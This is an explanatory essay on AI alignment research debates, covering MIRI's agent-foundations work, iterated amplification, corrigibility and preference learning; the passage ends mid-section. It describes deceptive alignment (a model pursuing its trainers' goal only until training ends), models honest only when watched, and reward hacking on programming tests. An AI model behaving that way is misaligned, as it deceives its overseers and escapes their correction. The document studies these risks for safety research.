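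Dewey agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they couldn't explain what it was doing, but he doubted that MIRI's research would provide an explanation. He couldn't find any case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a problem in a working AI system. He thought the closest thing to what MIRI wanted was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that builds on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, but it didn't appear to have been applicable to real systems. He also thought that a practical approximation of such a theory might need too much computation to run, or lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

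The research had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical research. Dewey was careful about how much to infer from this, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, though he thought it was a significant step forward for philosophy.

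He preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If this worked, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. Following Christiano, he argued that the system wouldn't need to understand human wishes perfectly. A system with only a vague understanding of people would still know that they don't want it to kill them, and would ask before doing anything doubtful. He thought that if researchers did need MIRI's kind of theory, earlier failures would probably reveal this in time. He admitted that some failures give no such warning, because they appear only when a system is already very capable.

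Dewey thought that if MIRI's theory reached maturity and researchers did little else, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research, which he expected to make the theory unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

Soares disagreed about the kind of mistake to worry about. He expected a serious flaw in an AGI design to usually result in a system that didn't work, or one that was obviously misaligned and that its developers couldn't work out how to fix. He was concerned about choices that look small early in a project but are very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still a major source of security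 holes decades later. He also thought the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes showed how useful basic theory could be to AI.

Those examples show that theory can matter, but not that MIRI had found the right theory. Dewey thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems since then have been large trained networks, which so far supports his doubts more than his alternative, because nobody has yet had to rely on human approval to control a system much more capable than the people judging it.

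A 10% chance of success can still justify a small research programme. Dewey thought some of this work deserved support because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. He also thought MIRI was about the right size. In the discussion *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, one reader quoted the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, who had argued that the field should cover a range of reasonable assumptions and that nobody else was exploring MIRI's. This is a good argument for having some people work on agent foundations, but it supports a much weaker claim than MIRI's, which was that catastrophe would be very likely without the theory.

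### Evolution and the aims of trained systems

Soares accepted much of the premise behind prosaic AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, by favouring genes that left more copies of themselves, so he thought engineers might reach AGI by similar means. But the people evolution produced like ice cream and video games and use birth control, rather than trying to spread their genes as widely as possible. Engineers who train a system very hard to achieve X could likewise end up with one that pursues something that was only correlated with X during training.

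Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. The animals of one generation collectively go through many billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits carries over to the next generation. Pope is mainly attacking the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead because human abilities did. The difference also matters for goals, because gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour, which gives trainers much finer control than evolution had. This control makes it easier to correct a bad goal that the trainers can detect, but it does not help with a goal that produces perfect behaviour throughout training.

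Part of the difficulty was that MIRI used the word "optimise" in two senses, as a commenter noticed in the discussion of Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). One was the mathematical sense, in which a procedure such as gradient descent searches for the highest or lowest value of a function, and the other was an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. The commenter thought the two had little in common. MIRI worried that optimisation in the mathematical sense could produce an agent that optimised in the other sense.

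*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) described this possibility in machine-learning terms. The base objective is what training rewards. An inner optimiser, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer", searches through possible plans or actions for ones that serve its own goal, the mesa-objective. Not every network searches in this way. One that labels photographs may simply apply a long series of learned tests.

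An inner optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its goal differs from the base objective but leads to similar behaviour in training. The most worrying form is deceptive alignment, in which the model understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its own ends. The paper gives three conditions for this:

- The model's goal must extend beyond the present, so that it cares about what happens after training has changed its weights.
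- The model must be able to understand that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training will end or because of something it does itself.

A model might want A while its trainers reward B. If it pursues A openly, the trainers will change it after a few rounds. If training lasts for 100 rounds and people then use the model for 10,000 more, it can pursue B during training and A afterward. This plan requires three conditions: the model must care about later rounds, it must know about the training, and the training must end. None of the reinforcement-learning agents that researchers were studying in 2019 came close to meeting all three.

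The simpler kind of failure was easier to produce. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its abilities had carried over to the new levels without its apparent goal of reaching the coin.

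This supports a modest form of the fourth premise, because the agent was trained for one goal and competently pursued another. It is not evidence of deception, because the agent knew nothing about its trainers. The agent may not have been an inner optimiser either, since a learned habit of running to the right would explain the same behaviour. The researchers made the problem much less common with an ordinary change to the training, putting the coin in other places in a small share of the levels. But they could do this only because they knew which two goals the original training had failed to separate, and trainers of a more complicated system might not know that.

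People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about what to do. Kosoy, who counts herself among the theorists, worries more about inner optimisers when an AI gets its abilities from brute-force search than when it gets them from a principled design. She argues that if people understood how agents work, they could design one with a goal they knew how to specify. MIRI had already started looking for a way to avoid gradient descent.

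### New foundations, mostly unpublished

In 2017 MIRI began a programme to find what Soares called entirely new foundations for optimisation. It wanted something as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but with inner workings that people could follow from the beginning. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic. This work also let MIRI use good engineers, where earlier it had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

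The new methods didn't have to match machine learning in speed or ease of use. Soares warned that they wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that most outsiders would probably find them of no practical interest. By Christiano's standard of competitiveness, this is a serious weakness. A commenter on Bensinger's post doubted that any replacement would even be simpler, because recognising a cat takes a complicated model, whatever method produces it.

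In November 2018 MIRI also announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that a better theory of optimisation might help people build more powerful AI, and he used two branches of mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell in advance whether it would. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for each result, which show how large the error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory alone isn't enough to recognise a cat, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning, so publishing something like it could help people build more powerful AI.

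Soares said that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because they might have to publish what they found, and that they thought more freely when they knew they wouldn't. MIRI also expected to save time, because half-formed ideas take a lot of work to explain and are of little use to anyone else. Soares also expected substantial drawbacks. Hiring and fundraising would be harder, and MIRI would get less outside criticism. One commenter, who was planning a dissertation on closely related problems, understood the decision but thought it would be frustrating to spend years repeating what MIRI already knew.

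In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Because so little of the work was public, other researchers can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the problem was too hard for a small group to solve in three years. MIRI had thought the programme was a promising way to attack alignment and had nothing comparable to replace it, though some alternative to gradient descent might still work.

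### After MIRI turned to policy

By 2021 some alignment researchers had lost patience with Yudkowsky's pessimism. Adam Shimi complained in a forum discussion that nobody had given a good argument that prosaic alignment was impossible, and that even some researchers at MIRI thought it could work. He compared MIRI, with some exaggeration, to founders of cancer research who insisted that only a very advanced mathematical theory, and never experiments on cells, could lead to a cure. One reply was that Yudkowsky was more like someone worried about ageing to whom people kept offering cancer treatments. Another was that he thought people would almost certainly fail at the task, not that it was impossible.

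In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than expected. The second was that the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Most of MIRI's researchers gave dates for AGI in a poll in autumn 2023, and the median was nine years away. In a dissenting note, one person at MIRI argued that research was still what the organisation did best.

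After this change, MIRI was still unconvinced by prosaic alignment. It thought people needed to understand AI much better before they built anything smarter than themselves, and it now wanted governments to provide the time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky no longer expects theorists to solve the problem either, at least not at their current level of intelligence. He objected when Kosoy's review described him as wanting to solve problems on paper. He doesn't think people can solve alignment that way, or by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping the results carry over to dangerous ones. His advice is to "back off and augment", which means stopping the development of powerful AI and first finding ways to make people more intelligent.

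He said he had some guesses about how such people might proceed, but that anyone who still needed his hints should wait. One commenter thought this attitude was bad for agent foundations as a field. Few twentieth-century physicists could have worked out quantum mechanics themselves, but many did useful work once someone had given them the basics. Another commenter asked why anyone who distrusts neural networks because nobody can analyse them should trust a greatly enhanced human brain, which nobody can analyse either. The best answer in the discussion was that people already care about each other to some extent, whereas a language model may give kind answers for reasons unrelated to caring. That is a reason to prefer enhanced people to AI, but it isn't a reason to assume that they would be safe with so much power.

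The research has continued, mainly outside MIRI, whose agent-foundations team left in 2024 to work independently. Kosoy is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because she is optimistic about her own mathematical programme. She also expects AGI to take longer than he or Christiano does, because she thinks current systems lack several key abilities that will need new ideas. If she is wrong, theorists will have much less time.

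Ngo has moved somewhat towards the theorists since 2018. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he now thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that they apply to agents of very different sizes. He therefore expects evidence from economics, sociology and politics to improve technical work on alignment. This is very different from the 2014 agenda, which dealt with idealised reasoners. It would let theorists compare their ideas with how companies and governments behave, which they have mostly been unable to do.

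## Iterated amplification and Yudkowsky's objections to it

Dewey's alternative to MIRI's theory was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano's specific procedure for this was iterated amplification, his most detailed attempt at a plan for aligning prosaic AGI. In 2018, Yudkowsky publicly explained why he thought it would fail.

### The algorithm

People can train an AI by showing it what to do or by judging what it has done. Neither works if the task is too hard for them to do or to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI that copies human opinions may be far from the best possible judge, and an AI that learns from results has to wait about ten years for each new piece of data. They propose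 that a person should use copies of the AI as assistants while she trains it:

1. She takes a question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer those.
3. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give her final answer directly, without splitting the question.
5. She starts again, with copies of the improved model as her assistants.

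Steps 1 to 3 are called amplification because the person and her assistants can together answer harder questions than the model can alone. Step 4 is called distillation. Ajeya Cotra's summary *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the cycle to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. Its network suggests moves, a slow search uses the network many times to find better ones, and the network is then trained to predict what the search would choose. The rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the only standard in iterated amplification is the person's own judgement about how to split questions and combine answers.

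The transport question might go as follows, with invented figures. The model is useless at first, so the person answers simple questions without it, such as how much track a plan needs or what a recent tunnel cost. The model learns to answer questions like these. In the first round, she considers which plan would be cheaper to build. She learns from copies of the model that plan A needs 20 km of track at $30 million per km, and that plan B needs 15 km, mostly underground, at $60 million per km. She works out totals of $600 million and $900 million and answers that plan A is cheaper. After many examples like this, including some about who would use each line, the model can answer such questions in one step.

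In the second round, she asks which plan is better overall. Her assistants now tell her directly that plan A is $300 million cheaper and that plan B would reach two districts that have no buses. She decides the extra service is worth the money and chooses plan B. The model learns to make value judgements like this one at the same time as it learns to compare costs.

If every question splits into three, a model that has been through ten rounds is roughly imitating a team of (3¹¹ − 1) ÷ 2 = 88,573 people. Nobody has to assemble this team, because each round splits a question only once and relies on what the model learned in earlier rounds. The finished model is an ordinary trained network, so it should cost about as much to run as any other. Cotra was less sure about the cost of training.

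### What has to hold at each step

Cotra lists three conditions: distillation must preserve alignment, amplification must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities by delegating to assistants, no matter how hard the problem is.

In the transport example, the first model has to answer as the person would, without picking up aims of its own. Her questions also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody asks whose homes a new line would destroy, every assistant can answer honestly and the recommendation can still be terrible. The assistants also have to understand what their answers are for. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which another researcher wrote and Christiano broadly endorsed, gives the example of a company that wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of assistants decides to aim for more views, and another raises the view count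 by counting every view three times.

The last step may be the most dangerous, because the new model could produce the right answers in training for reasons of its own. To prevent this, Christiano also wanted the model to explain why it gave each answer. The person and her assistants would check some of the explanations at random and punish any sign of subversion. They should always be more capable than the model they inspect, because amplification adds more capability than distillation loses. According to the FAQ, people often wrongly believe that Christiano relied on imitation alone to prevent subversion.

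But nobody knew how to get a model to explain all its reasoning in a way people could follow, which the FAQ calls a major open problem. Keeping a growing team of assistants aligned was another. Christiano could therefore describe in detail how the model would become more capable, but keeping it safe still depended on methods that had not been invented.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and his two co-authors tested the part they could describe. They replaced the person with a short program that split each kind of question into simpler ones, and trained a transformer on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and must work out where an item will be after as many as 63 shuffles. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, the program queries a copy of the model for its position after ten, then for where an item in that position will be after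 ten more. Another puzzle is to find the shortest route through a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. The program could look up the simplest facts, such as where one shuffle moves an item or whether a link joins two points, but the researchers did not give the model the answers to the harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised training on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at most a modest increase in training steps, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. After that, a second network trained to imitate the program could do the splitting. Needing so few calls would matter a great deal if a person had to do the program's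 job.

The result is informative because a model that learns mostly from copies of itself could easily drift into nonsense, and this one didn't. But the researchers had chosen puzzles that a simple program could split into smaller ones, and they said the experiments did not show whether people can do the same with interesting real questions. The puzzles had exact answers and involved no value judgements. The experiments also didn't test whether amplification preserves alignment, since a model that only tracks shuffled items has little opportunity to deceive anyone.

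### Imitation that is nearly right

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a version of the plan that Christiano didn't endorse. Christiano's replies appeared alongside Yudkowsky's objections.

Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about the plan's idea of imitating people exactly. When programmers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily check that the program works. It's much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only the properties she has.

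But imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build an AI that beats a particular old Go master than one whose play scholars can't tell from his. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to imitate people exactly would already be a superintelligence, so its builders would have to align it before they could use it to align anything else.

If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent. He was much more worried about a copy that merely passed for Christiano when people examined it, because it could differ from him in any way that people couldn't detect. If a powerful system chose the differences, they might all serve the same purpose rather than cancel out as random mistakes tend to.

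Christiano had once considered training a million different predictors, comparing their answers, and checking the disagreements against real people. Yudkowsky thought this would multiply the resources needed for training by a million. He also estimated, without much confidence, that the method would need 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or about 38,000 years of human thought. Christiano said he had become pessimistic about this method and had others in mind. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly make the plan fail.

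He also agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he had never meant to depend on it. He hoped that a stronger team of overseers could detect harmful purposes in a weaker model's reasoning, and that other techniques could find the rare situations where the model would behave badly. He said he would largely accept that the plan was doomed if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible.

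In the discussion of the FAQ, Christiano added that a model has to avoid failures that people can't recover from, but doesn't have to match human behaviour in every detail. It can avoid those failures by keeping well away from anything irreversible. This is a good answer for many everyday tasks, where a cautious assistant can ask first. One reader doubted that it would work for the most important tasks. If people want an AI's help to prevent a nuclear war, nearly every decision it makes will bear on avoiding catastrophe, so they can't treat that as a small separate requirement.

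### A bureaucracy of good people

Yudkowsky's next objection was that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned as a whole. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written instructions. Yudkowsky pointed out that if such a system orders a meal, the man can't make it order what he likes, because he doesn't know what it is saying. Similarly, people who each work for a day and pass messages to strangers might together run a powerful program that none of them understands, in which case their good intentions wouldn't affect what it did.

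Christiano thought systems become misaligned because something in them is searching hard for the wrong thing. He accepted that aligned agents can still carry out such a search together, and he had never claimed that aligned parts were enough to make the whole system aligned. He wanted to start with weak agents that contained no such search, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

Suppose the person choosing a transport plan asks 1,000 assistants for a report, and another assistant passes on whichever report seems most likely to convince her. Even if all the assistants are honest, this process selects for persuasiveness, and the most persuasive report may be wrong. A commenter accused Christiano of wilful blindness for claiming to have removed such pressures. Christiano replied that removing them was his goal, and that he was struggling with several. For example, members of the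 group may have to optimise for results to stay competitive, and some ideas may spread through the group because they are catchy.

Yudkowsky's objection shows that Christiano needed a rule for combining agents safely. Christiano agreed, and he didn't have one.

### Thinking that may not divide

Yudkowsky also doubted that many short periods of thought could replace a long one. He imagined assistants who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day ends. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. None of them would have time to understand it. They might manage it by following the instructions of a larger program, but then they wouldn't know whether anyone was using their invention for good or evil.

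Christiano thought people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each had only a short time. But he agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He wanted to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running the experiment.

One reader doubted that anyone could divide up a problem that would take a brilliant scientist a year, such as working out how to upload a human mind to a computer. Christiano asked whether the reader really thought that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. He could imagine them failing on problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people have to handle intuitively, or if each person saw only a tiny amount of information. But he couldn't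 see why a week each would be too short for working out how to upload a mind.

His scientists would do about 1,900 years of work to replace one, so he was allowing for enormous waste. That is reasonable because the split only has to produce somewhat better answers than the model could give alone, and distillation then makes it possible to produce those answers with little computation. Yudkowsky also argued, in the discussion of the FAQ, that much of human intelligence isn't verbal. Someone who could talk about Go but never improved by playing it would lack an important kind of intelligence, and a written chain of questions might lack it too.

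### Corrigibility over 100 rounds

A corrigible AI helps people notice and correct its mistakes, and doesn't resist being changed or switched off. Christiano didn't expect any model to learn human values perfectly, so he relied on corrigibility, which had to persist through every round of amplification.

Suppose each round preserves 99% of what matters and the losses are independent. After 100 rounds, the share left is:

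0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a process that looks almost perfect in each round would lose nearly two-thirds of what matters over all the rounds. There was a small effect like this in the puzzles. The model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate on questions that needed more levels of splitting.

The calculation assumes that no errors are corrected. If each round instead adds one percentage point of error, and a check then removes half of the accumulated error, the total never exceeds 2%. The splitting program for the puzzles included checks. If its assistants' answers contradicted each other, it returned a question mark instead of guessing. When looking for the next step on a route, it sometimes compared a suggestion with a random neighbouring point and kept the closer one, so it could improve on a poor answer.

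Christiano also proposed reliability amplification, which combines several assistants' answers to get a more reliable one. If each of 11 assistants is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right about 99% of the time. Voting helps much less if the assistants are copies of one model and share its blind spots, and it doesn't help at all if they all deceive the person who counts the votes. Assuming independence can be too pessimistic, because a misunderstanding that every round of amplification inherits may do no more damage after 100 rounds than after one. It can also be too optimistic, because a model that deliberately hides a bad goal could pass it on intact.

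Christiano thought that corrigibility had a simple core that people could teach, and that a somewhat corrigible system would want to correct its flaws and become more corrigible. For instance, an assistant that worries about being unhelpful would welcome better ways to find out whether it was. Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he thought that deference goes against how capable minds naturally work. He compared it to building a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is prime. Such a mind could exist, but the belief would conflict with everything else it knew about arithmetic, and trainers would struggle to preserve it as the system grew more capable.

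Christiano thought breeding animals for docility was a better comparison, and that there was a reasonable chance people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that deference is unnatural, since people have bred very obedient dogs. It's weaker evidence about minds much smarter than their breeders, because a dog can't work out which trait the breeder is selecting for and pretend to have it.

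Christiano paid people for good objections to his plan through his *Prize for probable problems*. He awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai, who argued that corrigibility would be hard to learn in small pieces. In one version of the plan, each person sees only a little information at a time, which makes them harder to manipulate. Dai doubted that people who saw so little could teach a system to understand its users. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

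### What each side conceded

Christiano said that Yudkowsky had described legitimate difficulties, and he largely agreed with him about them. Yudkowsky had also argued that anyone who can tell whether each small step of reasoning is safe already knows how to build a safe AI directly. Christiano agreed that people could probably use any safe approach to amplification to build a safe AI that doesn't use amplification, though it would take a very large amount of resources. He called that possibility a great reason to expect amplification to be hard.

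Yudkowsky conceded that the work was valuable, because he thought that directly addressing any difficulty in alignment was a large and unusual achievement, even if the idea didn't address most of the others. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. But he thought the plan would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence.

Christiano answered that agent-foundations research would run into most of the same problems. Its supporters would still have to keep a system from developing harmful aims unless they gave up large-scale machine learning, which he thought would be a very serious handicap. He saw a better than one-in-three chance that alignment is the kind of task where a solution keeps working as AI improves, and he believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't.

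Yudkowsky was right in 2018 that nobody had a complete plan. He said he couldn't find a single consistent version of the scheme that would work, and Christiano responded to the gaps with research problems that still had to be solved. But Christiano was also right that an incomplete plan can show people what to work on. By then he could name the two or three results the plan depended on.

### What became of the plan

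Evidence on how well dividing up hard questions works has been mixed. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. This let people supervise the work without reading an entire book. Readers who knew the book scored the summaries out of seven. Human-written summaries averaged about six, a score the best model's summaries received only 5% of the time. They received a five 15% of the time. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, as one might expect when no person or model reads the whole book.

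Debate ran into a more worrying problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 after studying debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could give a long argument that contained a mistake, without either side knowing where it was. If 100 steps all look plausible and only one is wrong, an honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge which step is wrong. A person who combines her assistants' answers could face the same problem.

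Kosoy thinks plans of this kind treat reasoning too much like a formal proof, which people can check one line at a time. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may first have to learn its concepts, which can't be done from a single small piece. The book summaries and the physics debates both fit her criticism, but neither shows that a better way of dividing the work would fail.

Christiano turned to theory. In a 2021 essay on his research method, he said he wanted to rule out "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, whatever the facts about machine learning were. He still proposed methods and looked for reasons they would fail, but he now changed a method if he could think of any plausible story in which it produced such an AI, even one that seemed unlikely. This let him discard ideas without waiting for systems powerful enough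 to test them on.

Christiano had called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky objected that it was the default result, and that nobody could yet sketch a system that avoided it. Christiano changed the wording, but compared the problem to a malicious file that takes over a computer when someone opens it. Such failures are common in carelessly written software, but programmers can still hope to rule them out completely. He thought better alignment theory might remove a quarter to a half of the total risk. He was optimistic mostly because he hoped ordinary improvisation would work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation.

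By December 2021, when Filan interviewed him, Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center. That year the center focused on how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Christiano had pointed this out to Yudkowsky as one of the gaps, and the center now treated it as a problem in its own right. In her review of his debate with Yudkowsky, Kosoy wrote that, as far as she knew, the work hadn't yet produced a complete solution even by Christiano's standards.

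Other researchers have continued parts of the original plan. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed another form of debate to deal with arguments whose flaws are hard to find. One AI splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the conclusion isn't too sensitive to those estimates. Their result helps with the problem Barnes and Christiano found, but it doesn't show how many real questions meet this condition.

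*EnsemW2S* (2025) also uses several weak systems to supervise a stronger one, but it doesn't split questions into parts. The researchers train several weak models on human-level examples, combine their predictions one token at a time, and use the result to train a stronger model. This improved the stronger model's performance on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. The method is much easier to run than iterated amplification because no person has to coordinate the assistants. But it also means that nobody decides what a good answer is, which was the person's main job in Christiano's scheme.

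## Whether methods tested on small models carry over to powerful ones

Nobody can test a safety method on a superhuman system before one exists. Researchers who work on today's models therefore depend on transfer, the degree to which a safety method or finding from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones. A method can transfer in one respect and fail in another. Suppose a company trains a small model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, then gives a much larger model the same training. It could ask:

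- Does the method still run? The training might cost too much, or people might be unable to judge the larger model's answers.
- Does it still improve behaviour? The larger model might bluff less after training, or it might just bluff more convincingly.
- Does it still secure good motives? The larger model might admit ignorance because it aims to be accurate, or only because it has learned that someone may be checking.

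A motive here is whatever in the network determines how it acts when circumstances change, whether or not that involves feeling. The company can answer the questions about cost and behaviour by trying the method. Motives are harder to test, because a model that is honest only when watched will pass any test it recognises as one. Such a model may do limited harm while people can retrain it or switch it off, but it could be disastrous once they can't.

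### From Atari to InstructGPT

Preference learning uses human comparisons to train a reward model, which then trains another system. It has the longest record of any method in this debate. After the 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification by the end of that year. He later said both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. An early prototype used an older kind of language model and didn't look promising enough to scale up.

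The summaries in the 2019 experiment mostly copied their sources. In a 2020 follow-up, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI supervised their labellers much more closely. Labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time about which of two summaries was better. They had agreed only 46% of the time in 2019, but they were then choosing the best of four summaries, where guessing gives 25% agreement instead of 50%, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

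In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked its answers to other requests, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

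InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. In the Atari experiments, paying people for comparisons would have more than doubled the cost of a run. The 2% figure leaves out the contractors' pay, but it suggests that alignment took a smaller share of total resources as models grew. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages, although nearly all its training examples were in English.

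So the method still ran, and it improved behaviour in situations its examples barely covered. But when explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT gave more toxic answers than GPT-3. The contractors had rewarded it for doing what users asked, and it complied with bad requests too.

Developers still train models on preferences, often with a simpler procedure that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, called direct preference optimisation. In the 2019 experiment, the model earned the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal model under that rule makes high-scoring answers more likely by a predictable amount. A developer can therefore work backwards from the model's own probabilities to the score they imply:

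implied score = β × log(new model's probability of the answer ÷ original model's probability)

Each score also includes a constant, but it is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The developer can put these scores straight into the formula that predicts which answer a person will prefer, without a separate reward model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the model 20 times as likely to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B. The implied scores are 0.30 and −0.07, which gives a 59% chance that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, the next step of training moves the two scores further apart.

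The amount of data has grown too. The Atari agents were trained with 5,500 comparisons. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report about 300,000 preference pairs for the openly documented model Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

### Did it mainly speed up commercial AI?

Some people who worry about advanced AI wish safety researchers had never developed preference learning, because it helped companies turn language models into products. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had wanted to work on harder problems, such as supervising a system that people can't easily judge. But the proposed solutions, including debate and amplification, also train AI on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this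 was impractical. He also thought it would be hard to interest anyone in fixing a subtle flaw in a method nobody had built.

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A critic in the discussion thought the effect was much larger. The critic believed that preference learning was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation. The critic also thought that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect.

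Their estimates were closer than they seemed. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate, and thought the increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic replied that this money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If the effect grows in proportion, the money would bring AGI forward by three to ten weeks.

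The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, which was often hostile to users. Relying on another reader's guess about its training, the critic thought Microsoft had used the next best method after preference learning, and called the result "economically unviable". If the guess was right, preference learning mattered a good deal commercially, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

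Another commenter noticed a tension in Christiano's defence. If companies would soon have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers who developed it first did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. This applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the balance depends on what researchers learned from studying capable chatbots a little earlier. Preference learning probably did speed up commercial AI, by weeks or a few months on both sides' estimates. That doesn't seem to have been its main effect, since it also gave researchers models to examine for subtler failures.

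### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported one such failure. They trained a model on extra text that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program report success before the tests have run. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing tasks they knew allowed cheating.

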